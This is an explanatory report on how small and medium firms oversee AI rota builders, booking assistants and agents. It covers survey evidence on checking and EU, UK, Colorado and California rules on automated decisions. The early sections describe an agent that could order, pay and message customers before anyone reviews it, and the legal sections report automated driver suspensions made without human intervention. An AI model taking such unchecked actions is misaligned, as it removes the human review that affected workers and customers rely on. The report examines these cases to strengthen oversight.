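# Human oversight of AI scheduling, decision support and coordination in small and medium-sized firms

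## How small firms use AI to coordinate work, and who checks it

Small and medium-sized firms are those with fewer than 250 employees. They include micro firms with under 10 employees, small firms with 10 to 49 and medium firms with 50 to 249. All of them have to decide who does what, when and in what order, and a growing number give part of that work to software. In AI-mediated coordination, software makes or recommends these decisions, or passes work between people. Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, check, change or stop what an AI system does.

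Oversight requires people with time and authority, and small firms have few of them. A supermarket chain has managerial redundancy, meaning that more than one person is able and authorised to make or check a management decision. If the store manager misses a mistake in the rota, an area manager or the payroll office may still spot it. In a firm with only one manager, the same person sets up the software, corrects its output and handles customer complaints, so no other manager can catch what that person misses.

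### What the software does

A rota builder turns a list of people and a list of shifts into a timetable. The owner of a café with nine staff enters everyone's contracted hours, days off and skills, plus a rule that Saturday needs four people and one of them must hold the keys. The software then proposes names for each shift. It uses only what the owner has entered, so if a waiter texts to ask for Saturday off and the owner forgets to enter it, the rota will have him working.

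A job-assignment tool matches individual jobs to workers, usually by skill, location and free time. Mónica Taher, co-owner of the cleaning firm Avanti Green Eco Cleaning, used to spend hours each week working out which crew should go where and when, according to PYMNTS's *Small Businesses Find Their Next Hire May Be an AI Agent* (2026).

A bakery's demand forecasting software might use past sales, the day of the week and the weather to predict sales of 140 loaves on Friday, and the baker still chooses how many to bake. But if the forecast feeds straight into a rota builder, a forecast that is too low leaves the shift short-staffed, and someone looking only at the rota will not see why.

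A customer-booking assistant talks or writes to customers, offers free slots and puts the appointment in the diary. A hair salon's assistant might take a call at nine in the evening and book the caller in for 10.15 on Tuesday. If the stylist is away on Tuesday, the salon has to break a promise to a customer, which is worse than redrawing a rota.

An AI agent takes actions itself, such as booking, messaging or paying, as well as giving advice. If a heating firm's usual supplier runs out of a pump, an agent could order and pay for one elsewhere, reschedule the visit and text the customer before anyone at the firm has checked any of it. The line between agents and other tools is blurry. A booking assistant that confirms appointments without asking anyone is an agent, and a rota builder comes close once the owner turns on automatic publishing.

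### An imaginary repair company

A hypothetical company that repairs boilers and kitchen appliances employs 24 people: the owner, one office coordinator and 22 technicians. Each week, software assigns 400 jobs, about 18 per technician, and makes about 12 wrong assignments. It might send a technician without a gas qualification to a boiler, or schedule one technician for two visits half an hour apart at opposite ends of the county. An AI assistant answers the phone and books the visits, so for many of the 400 jobs, nobody at the company has heard the customer's call.

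We assume 12 mistakes in 400 assignments, or 3%, to keep the arithmetic simple. At that rate, the coordinator has roughly a 40% chance of going through 30 assignments without coming across a mistake. The software will therefore look reliable to her on most mornings, but it will still send a dozen technicians to the wrong place or at the wrong time every week.

### Approving, watching and sampling

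The company can put a person in charge of those assignments in three ways.

Under prior approval, an output takes effect only after a person accepts it. The coordinator opens each assignment and either accepts the system's recommendation or overrides it by changing or rejecting it. This takes her six hours and 40 minutes a week at one minute per job, or 20 hours, about half of a full-time post, at three minutes. She has a chance to stop all 12 mistakes before a van leaves, but people who approve a long run of good outputs tend to check less carefully, which researchers call automation bias. Jobs also wait whenever she is at lunch.

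Construction firms and firms with machinery reported that most of their AI-powered machines had settings requiring a human to authorise what the machine was used for, according to *AI Adoption Research*, a study of UK businesses that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned in 2025.

The company could instead let the software act and have someone watch, with the power to stop it. The coordinator keeps the day's board open and steps in when an assignment looks wrong. A diagram in governance writer Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each action, from one "on the loop", who can abort it. It also shows a position outside the loop, where the person has no time to step in. A small firm can drift into this third position without noticing. If the software assigns tomorrow's jobs at four in the afternoon,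 the coordinator has until morning to reverse a bad one. But if the phone assistant confirms a visit while the customer is still on the line, she can only ring the customer back.

Sampled review means checking a random share of outputs after they have taken effect. Checking 40 jobs a week at a minute each takes the coordinator 40 minutes. On average, the sample will contain 1.2 of the 12 wrong assignments, so it misses most mistakes and catches the rest too late for the customers affected. It does let her estimate how often the software goes wrong and whether that rate is changing. The jobs must be chosen at random for this, because checking only those that drew complaints wouldn't show the error rate across all jobs.

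A large firm can give these tasks to different people, with a dispatcher approving, a control room monitoring and an auditor sampling, so that nobody checks their own work. Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody both carries out and approves the same action. At the repair company, the coordinator does all of these tasks. If she approves 400 assignments and later samples 40 of them, she is reviewing her own approvals and will probably miss whatever she missed the first time. The owner could do the sampling instead in only 40 minutes, but may know less than she does about which technician can fix what, and would have less time for quoting, hiring and the accounts.

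### How many small firms use AI

AI use rises with firm size in every 2026 survey that breaks the figures down by size. The UK's Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 28% of businesses with up to nine employees used at least one AI technology, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. Among those that handle digitised data, 41% of micro firms, 51% of small firms, 58% of medium firms and 82% of large firms used AI.

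Why are the second set of figures so much higher? The data survey leaves out firms that keep no digital data, and it counts any use of AI for any purpose, free chatbots included. The ONS works from a list of specific technologies. Other surveys differ again in whom they ask:

- The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is the second wave of the DSIT study, with 3,503 telephone interviews.
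- The British Chambers of Commerce ran an online survey, which ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption as study finds half of SMEs using AI* summarises. ISER is the Institute for Social and Economic Research.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

| Figures from | Firms covered | Share using AI |
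|---|---|---|
| Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, on the second wave | UK, five or more employees | 32% (16% a year earlier) |
| ONS | UK, 10 or more employees | 35% |
| UK government | UK, any size, handling digitised data | 41% |
| ISER | UK, 668 firms, 94% of them under 250 staff | 54% (35% in 2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Four countries, senior executives answering | 69% |

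Surveys of executives produce high estimates of AI use partly because executives answer for the whole firm, and can say yes if a single team uses one tool. The ONS explains that lower estimates tend to capture direct use by workers or particular business functions. The same executives reported using AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

None of these percentages measures AI-mediated coordination. The most common use of AI in the UK government's data survey was looking things up, in place of a search engine. Customer-service chatbots, the closest item on its list to a booking assistant, were used by 4% of micro firms, 6% of small firms and 7% of medium firms, compared with 21% of large firms. Among micro, small and medium firms that used AI, fewer than a third in each group had connected their AI tools to their existing business systems, a connection that a scheduling tool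 would normally need.

AI agents are rarer still. DSIT's early 2025 survey, the only one that counted them among firms this small, found that 7% of AI users, or 59 firms, had what it called agentic AI. More recently, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 22% from smaller ones. Those smaller organisations include companies with revenue of several hundred million dollars, so the 22% can't be applied to a firm of 24 people. The repair company, with software assigning every job and an assistant on the phone, is well ahead of most firms its size, though it may not stay unusual for long if adoption keeps doubling.

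### Why estimates of algorithmic management differ

Researchers use the term algorithmic management for software that automates or supports managers' tasks, and estimates of how common it is vary widely. According to the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of firms in the United States have at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Yet only 5% of AI-using businesses told the UK government that they had tools that make decisions without human involvement.

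Both can be right because they measure different things. The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it had any one of 15 kinds of tool, whether or not the tool involved AI. Even software that collects data about workers without processing it counted, so a digital time clock could qualify. The OECD attributes the high overall rates to this broad definition. Four of the 15 kinds come close to coordination, namely tools that allocate schedules, allocate activities, assign clients to workers or give task instructions. Counting only firms with at least one of these lowers the European average to 69% and Japan's rate to 25%, while the United States stays at about 90%. These rates still include plenty of ordinary scheduling software with no AI. The UK question is much narrower. It excludes any tool whose output a person has to accept, so a firm that practises prior approval would not count.

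Survey results also depend on who answers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers, but a firm with an owner and one coordinator hardly has a mid-level manager to survey. The European Working Conditions Survey interviews workers, who may not know whether a person or a program drew up their rota. The European Survey of Enterprises on New and Emerging Risks is answered by the person who knows most about health and safety at a workplace, and that person may think first of machines that set the pace of work.

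Adoption rates also depend on whether a survey counts firms or workers. Suppose nine firms have five employees each, one firm has 255, and only the largest uses scheduling software. Then 10% of firms use it, but 85% of workers are employed by a firm that does. Measuring adoption among small firms requires a count of firms, broken down by size, from a survey that asks about a specific tool. Published headline rates for algorithmic management rarely meet all three requirements.

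### What firms report about checking

On checking, the most detailed evidence by firm size is the 2025 survey from DSIT. Its interviewers completed 3,500 telephone interviews with UK private businesses of five or more employees between February and May 2025, and 700 of those businesses used AI. They asked the users how much human input or checking AI outputs received:

| Answer | Share of AI users |
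|---|---|
| Significant input or checking | 67% |
| Some | 17% |
| A little | 10% |
| None | 2% |
| It varies, or don't know | 4% |

The headline figure of 84% with "at least some" checking adds the top two rows. Another 12% checked a little or not at all.

Among both micro and large firms, 87% reported at least some checking, compared with 77% of medium firms. DSIT gives no separate figure for firms of 10 to 49 people, the group that includes the repair company. A rough estimate from the published totals and survey weights is 82%.

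The second wave showed a similar pattern. According to Saxton, the overall figure fell to 81% in 2026, and 8% of medium firms reported no checking at all, against under 1% of large ones. He reads the overall change as a decline in checking, but a three-point drop is weak evidence. With 700 AI users in the first wave, sampling error alone is almost three points in either direction, before allowing for any error in the second. The finding that medium firms reported less checking looks more reliable because it appeared in both years. Saxton guesses that at this size several teams are using AI before anyone has the authority to oversee it. Another possible explanation is who answers the survey. In a firm of seven, that person often uses the tool and knows whether they check it, while the head of technology in a firm of 150 may not see the checking that goes on.

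DSIT's 100 follow-up interviews, 59 of them with firms of 5 to 49 employees, give more detail on how firms check AI outputs. Most businesses said that someone always reviewed the outputs, usually the person who had used the tool. One micro firm described an employee generating a blog post with ChatGPT and then proofreading it. Only a few firms had a set procedure, generally a checklist. Firms that did no checking tended to use AI rarely or to have started recently, though one large firm that used ChatGPT to save time said "There is no oversight required." Very few firms had internal guidelines for using AI responsibly.

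The share of firms that report having a policy depends heavily on how the question is asked. In the UK government's data survey, only 17% of AI-using businesses reported having no policy, but in interviews hardly anyone had written one. Perhaps some survey respondents counted an understanding between colleagues as a policy.

These findings are of limited use to the repair company. The 84% mostly reflects people reading text, since 85% of the AI users in the survey used language tools and only 21% used machine learning, the technique behind most forecasts. Mistakes in an assignment are often harder to spot than mistakes in text, because a wrong assignment looks like a right one until someone remembers, for example, that the technician has no gas qualification. DSIT also left out health, social care and education, so care homes, which run on rotas, barely feature. Only 9% of the businesses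 its interviewers called completed the survey.

Staff also use AI without their managers' knowledge. DSIT surveyed the person responsible for technology in each business, and acknowledges that its survey cannot measure unapproved use. The gap between reported and actual use could be wide. The ONS found that 55% of employees reported using AI for work or education in mid-2026, when 35% of businesses with 10 or more staff reported using it. Study and self-employment account for some of that difference, but some of it is presumably staff using tools that nobody has checked.

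The main gap in these surveys is that none of them measured whether checking works. That would require a catch rate, the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer finds, which a telephone interview cannot produce. The published report does not give the wording of the checking question, because it prints a different question (about the share of staff expected to use AI) under the results. Respondents decided for themselves what "significant" meant. Some firms do let mistakes through. One micro retailer told DSIT that AI "gets it wrong quite a lot of times" in customer emails, and that this had led to refunds and false information. The owner of the repair company would truthfully tell an interviewer that the coordinator goes through every assignment, and that would count as significant checking whether she finds eleven of the week's twelve mistakes or two.

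## What the law requires of a small employer

A small employer's legal duties depend on what the software decides about a worker, whether the person who reviewed that decision could really have changed it, and which country or US state's law applies. Having someone review every assignment therefore doesn't settle whether the employer complies. An employer in the EU has to consider both the AI Act and data protection law. In the UK the main rule is in data protection law, while Colorado and California have their own rules. Hardly any of these laws exempt a firm for being small, but most routine rota changes fall outside the strictest of them.

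### When a scheduling tool is high-risk in the EU

An employer in the EU should first find out whether its tool is high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act gives most duties to the provider, the company that supplies a system, and some to the deployer, the organisation that uses it at work. The repair company would be a deployer. A British firm can often skip this step, but the law firm Cooley points out that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems.

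Some rota software isn't AI under the Act. The definition covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and a recital excludes programs that only carry out rules people wrote. The definition covers a program that learns from last year's rotas, but not a spreadsheet that rotates staff through the Saturday shift.

For people already in work, Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk the use of AI to make decisions that affect the terms of their employment, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour, or allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". It does not list task allocation in general.

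The nine-person café's rota builder uses only what the owner enters and allocates work by availability, so it is probably not high-risk. It would be on the list of high-risk uses if it allocated work by individual behaviour, for example by giving the busy Saturday shifts to the waiters with the highest sales per hour, or by keeping anyone with three late arrivals off the breakfast shift. This would be true even if the resulting rota were identical.

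Many tools are harder to classify. The repair company's software uses information about who has a gas qualification. That could be called a personal characteristic, though a legal requirement for the job seems quite different from a trait. A rota tool can also affect the terms of employment without evaluating anyone, for instance by setting the weekly hours of a worker who has none guaranteed. A careful owner would ask the supplier in writing what data the tool uses to choose between people, and whether the supplier treats the tool as high-risk.

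Even a tool on the list can escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of these limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as turning staff's texts about days off into calendar entries;
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as tidying the layout of a completed rota;
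- detecting where a manager has departed from an earlier pattern of decisions, without replacing or influencing the manager's judgement unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, such as collecting the timesheets that a manager will read before an appraisal.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The UK kept the same definition, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes it in *What is ADM?* (2026). Profiling is automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as work performance, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. The exception therefore doesn't cover a tool that ranks a café's waiters by sales, however small the café. Software that predicts from past visits how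 long each technician will take is also profiling, but software that sends the nearest van arguably isn't, because it only measures a distance.

The supplier must make the Article 6(3) assessment. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a supplier that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before putting the tool on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The supplier must also register the tool in an EU database. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and the Council refused and only simplified the procedure. A small firm can ask its supplier for the registration entry, which is much easier than doing the legal analysis itself.

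An employer can lose this protection by putting a tool to a new use. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The café owner might do this by pasting everyone's sales and lateness records into a general chatbot and asking it who should work on Saturday. It is debatable whether one such request is enough to trigger the article, but making one every week looks risky. A firm that already uses a chatbot for its emails could easily take on these duties by accident.

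### What the employer must do with a high-risk tool

Article 26 requires the employer, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also monitor how the system works, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights. If the employer controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. It must tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system at work.

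Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help the person stay aware of automation bias.

The software provider and the employer can't make up for each other's failures. If the dispatch software assigns a technician to a job without showing why, a coordinator with full authority to change the assignment may still be unable to tell whether it is wrong. If the software shows its reasons and has a reject button, but the owner has told her to leave the schedule alone, the employer has failed to do its part even though the provider has done its own.

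The Act allows one person to oversee an employment tool. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own staff, so a café owner can oversee the tool herself, but she must understand it well enough to do so.

### When the duties start and what small firms are spared

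The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including employment tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market before the new date will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. That could spare an employer whose rota builder never changes. But suppliers update online software all the time, and a major redesign in 2028 could bring an old tool under the rules without the employer noticing.

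One duty that already applies concerns customers. Since 2 August 2026, people have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, as Lewis Silkin notes. The Act requires the provider to build in this disclosure. An EU firm with a phone assistant like the repair company's should ring its own number to check that the assistant identifies itself as AI.

Lawyers disagree about how the Omnibus changed the duty to train staff. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Cooley says the Commission and the member states now have the duty to support firms in developing it. Lewis Silkin and ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, hold that firms must still take measures themselves but don't have to guarantee a result. An employer that trains its staff and keeps a record of the training is safe on either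 reading. Whoever oversees a high-risk tool will need proper training anyway, because the Omnibus did not change that requirement in Article 26.

The reliefs for small firms do not change the oversight requirements. Orrick lists simpler technical documentation, lighter expectations on quality management, priority access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for testing AI) and lower caps on fines. The Omnibus extended all of these to firms with fewer than 750 employees that meet a turnover or balance-sheet limit. Documentation, quality management and sandboxes mainly matter to companies that build AI systems, so a café that rents rota-building software gains nothing from them.

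The caps on fines help smaller employers. For a breach of Article 26, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized firm, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000.

### Decisions made by software alone

The GDPR already applies to these tools, including those that aren't high-risk or aren't AI. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes how European regulators read it as a ban with three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract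 or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Employers will struggle to rely on consent, because regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse their boss.

An employer doesn't avoid Article 22 by having a person pass on the computer's answer. The regulators' guidelines require human involvement that is "not a token review". In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can be an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a software supplier's reliability score for each waiter might count as the decision if the owner simply dismisses whoever scores lowest.

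The employer must also be able to explain such a decision. The court ruled in February 2025 that organisations have to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that they can't refuse just by calling these a trade secret. This is difficult for a small firm when only its supplier knows how the score works.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber, a company nothing like a small firm, €824,990,000, the largest fine so far under Article 22. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's systems suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with no human intervention. Uber says its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver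 suspensions*.

The regulators treated these decisions as significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn. A small employer that lets software stop giving someone shifts does much the same on a smaller scale. Small employers are less likely to attract a regulator's attention, and the Uber case took six years from the first complaint, made on behalf of more than 170 drivers. But the GDPR doesn't set a lower maximum fine for small firms. The fine for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although regulators must keep each fine proportionate.

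### The UK test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow software to make most significant decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) gives 5 February 2026 as the date the new regime began. The ICO, quoted on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

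According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules on automated decision-making (ADM) apply only when a system makes a significant decision about a person and that decision is solely automated, meaning that no human is meaningfully involved. The rest of data protection law applies even when the ADM rules don't.

Most firms that keep a person in charge will rely on the human part of this test. For the involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the person to:

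- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision about an individual before it takes effect, and the firm should record what the person did. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because some decisions would then take effect unchecked. Reviewing a sample of significant decisions therefore doesn't make the rest human decisions. The same is true of every case a manager lets through when she watches a screen and steps in only now and then.

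Setting up the system or entering its data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. For example, a café owner who enters everyone's availability and publishes whatever schedule the system produces has not been meaningfully involved in the result.

This guidance is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026), and there was no sign of a final version by early December. The articles are already in force, so an employer has to comply with them now and can treat the draft as the regulator's current view. The ICO also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which the guidance will inform, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

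If a significant decision is solely automated, the employer must give the worker information about it and enable the worker to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human intervention, which is a review the worker can request afterwards, from human involvement in the original decision. A firm with one manager will usually find it simpler to involve the manager in the original decision. It makes few significant decisions, and spending twenty minutes on each is less trouble than running an appeals process in which the manager reviews her own software's decisions.

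Health information and other special category data come under a stricter rule. The ICO says an organisation may base a solely automated significant decision on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or a law provides the basis and a substantial public interest condition also applies. An employer whose tool cuts people's hours because of their sick leave would find it hard to meet either requirement.

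In October 2026 the ICO warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*).

### A rota, a cut in hours and a dismissal

If the café's software moves a waiter from Wednesday to Thursday because of who is available, this is probably not automated decision-making (ADM) under UK law. The ICO doesn't consider software to be making a decision when it applies a rule that a human has already set, and moving a shift by a day rarely affects anyone as seriously as, for example, an automatic refusal of credit. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR would probably not apply either. The owner may still want to check the rota, but these rules don't require her to.

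Whether a decision has a significant effect can depend on the person. A lost shift may only inconvenience a student but cost someone with no guaranteed hours a week's rent. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently separate the people who face significant effects from those who don't. The owner of a nine-person firm can often do this because she knows who depends on the hours, but it is much harder in a firm of 200.

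Suppose the software predicts that a waiter will sell little next month and cuts her hours from 30 a week to 18, reducing her pay by 40%. In the ICO's nearest example, an algorithm sets a factory worker's pay rate for each shift by predicting his productivity, and nobody reviews the result. The ICO classes this as automated decision-making (ADM). The cut in the waiter's hours is almost certainly ADM too if the café owner only presses "publish". The owner makes the decision herself if she looks at the sales figures, remembers that the waiter spent the month training a new colleague, and is free to leave the hours as they were. She should make a note of this review at the time.

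A dismissal is significant under any interpretation of the law. The ICO gives a milder example, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. It accepts this as meaningful human involvement. In a café with no HR manager, the owner has to do the review herself.

If an employer let software dismiss someone, the UK's rules on automated decision-making would require safeguards but would not forbid the dismissal outright. The employer could still lose an unfair dismissal claim, because sacking someone without hearing their side is hard to defend. In the EU, the same dismissal would breach Article 22 of the GDPR unless one of its three exceptions applied.

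### Platform work and the EU's further plans

Firms that organise work through an app should also check the EU's Platform Work Directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so the exact duties depend on each country's statute. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Platforms must also evaluate how their automated systems affect workers at least every two years.

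The directive covers digital labour platforms of any size and protects self-employed workers as well as employees. A small agency that takes bookings through an app and lets software assign its cleaners could be a platform, but a café that uses a rota builder is not.

Similar rules may follow for ordinary workplaces. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management covering workers in general. The Commission has been considering the subject for its planned Quality Jobs Act. These plans create no duties for employers until the Parliament and the member states agree on a law.

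### Colorado and California

In May 2026 Colorado repealed a broad AI law before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" in seven areas. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that employment is one of them and that the law gives employees and job applicants rights they don't have under the state's privacy act. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as focused on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

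The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, six weeks before the start date. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) highlights Rule 6.2, which presumes that a tool materially influenced a decision if it produced a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the decision-maker considered, how much time they had and whether they had authority to disagree.

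If a UK owner studies a score and then makes up her own mind, the rules on automated decision-making don't apply to the decision. In Colorado, the state's rules apply even then, unless she can show that the score made no real difference.

Business groups objected to the timetable. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The state had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and he argued that this gave businesses nothing definite to plan around.

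Colorado's 2024 law would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from several duties. The new law may not include the same exemption.

Only some of California's rules have size thresholds. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In practice, the act covers businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $26.6 million (adjusted for inflation) or trade heavily in personal data, so most small firms are exempt.

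California's rules matter to medium-sized firms above the threshold because the list of significant decisions expressly includes allocating work to employees, along with pay, promotion and dismissal. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The business must then give notice before using the technology, explain its use to people who ask, and in some cases let them opt out.

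Another California law, SB 947, applies to employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate its output, and can't use the output if the person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the worker that it used the system and that a person reviewed the decision, and name someone to contact. Employers may face a civil penalty of $500 for each violation.

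Accounts of the corroboration duty differ. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) says the reviewer must use information from outside the system. CDF Labor Law, writing before the governor signed the bill, thought the reviewer could use either the system's own data or other relevant information. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) mentions only "relevant supporting information". A manager who checks independent evidence, such as the personnel file or a colleague's account, satisfies all three descriptions. Independent evidence is also a better check because it can reveal errors in the system's data, such as clock-in times recorded by a faulty clock, that rereading the data would miss.

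SB 947 doesn't cover an ordinary rota, though cutting someone's hours as a punishment would presumably count as discipline. California's regulations against discrimination by automated systems took effect in October 2025, and the state law behind them generally covers employers with five or more employees.

### What compliance costs

The ICO estimates that its guidance will cost each organisation £111. Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), assumes that one manager reads the 14,184 words once at 75 words a minute, which takes three hours and ten minutes, at £35 an hour including non-wage costs. The ICO calls the figure a lower bound and expects it to be too low for large organisations where several teams have to read the guidance.

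In a small firm only one person may need to read the guidance, so £111 could be about right for the cost of reading it. But the figure leaves out the cost of all the work that follows, such as changing procedures, checking suppliers, keeping records and answering workers' requests. The ICO attributes most of those costs to the legislation and doesn't estimate them. It also doesn't estimate how many wrong decisions the guidance will prevent.

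For the repair company, the cost depends on which decisions the owner has to review. If six decisions a year about pay or discipline take an hour each, reviewing them costs £210 a year at the ICO's hourly rate. Spending a minute checking each of the 400 assignments made every week would cost about £12,000 a year, and the UK's automated decision-making rules are unlikely to require this for routine jobs. There may still be good business reasons to check some of them.

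Few small firms report making decisions by software alone. The ICO cites a 2024 government survey in which 1% of small businesses used automated decision-making, compared with 10% of large ones. It suspects that many firms call their tools "decision support" because a person is involved somewhere, though some of those people may not be involved enough to meet the ICO's own criteria.

The EU's high-risk rules cost suppliers far more. ACT cites Commission assessments that put the cost of compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros, and complains that a later deadline doesn't reduce it. Small employers may pay part of this cost through their subscriptions.

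The table covers the decisions a small employer is most likely to face.

| Decision | Rule | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling shifts by availability, EU or UK | Usually outside the high-risk and ADM rules | No specific oversight duty; check for workers whose pay depends on the result | Not applicable |
| Allocating work by behaviour or traits, EU | AI Act, Annex III and Article 26 | Competent overseer with authority, monitoring, logs for six months, notice to workers | 2 December 2027 |
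| Large cut in hours or dismissal by software alone, EU | GDPR, Article 22 | Banned unless an exception applies; human intervention and a right to contest under the contract and consent exceptions | In force since May 2018 |
| Large cut in hours or dismissal by software alone, UK | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Information, representations, human intervention, right to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
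| The same decisions after a manager's real review, UK | Outside the ADM rules | Review before the decision takes effect; keep a record | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| Suspending or removing a platform worker, EU | Platform Work Directive | A human being takes the decision | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Employment decision that a tool materially influences, Colorado | SB 26-189 | Notice, records, human review | 1 January 2027 |
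| Allocating work, setting pay or dismissing with little or no human involvement, California | State privacy rules, mainly for firms with revenue above about $26.6 million | Notice before use, access to information, opt-out in some cases | 1 January 2027 |
| Discipline or dismissal based mainly on software, California | SB 947, any number of workers | Human corroboration, notice to the worker | 1 July 2027 |

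## Assigning responsibility when there are only one or two managers

To oversee a scheduling tool, someone has to approve it, set its rules, check its outputs, receive complaints, stop it when it goes wrong and answer for the result. A large firm already has separate people for most of these tasks. A firm with one or two managers can't separate them all, so it has to choose which ones are most important to keep separate.

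### Who does what

| Job | Example at the repair company | Usual holder in a large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a tool | Deciding to let an AI assistant answer the phone | Purchasing and IT, after legal advice |
| Setting its rules | Entering 45 minutes as the length of a boiler service | Operations planners |
| Checking outputs | Going through tomorrow's assignments | Dispatchers or shift supervisors |
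| Receiving complaints | Hearing from a customer whose technician never came | Customer service, or HR for staff |
| Stopping it | Going back to manual booking on a Monday morning | Duty manager |
| Answering for the result | Refunding the customer, replying to a regulator | A director |

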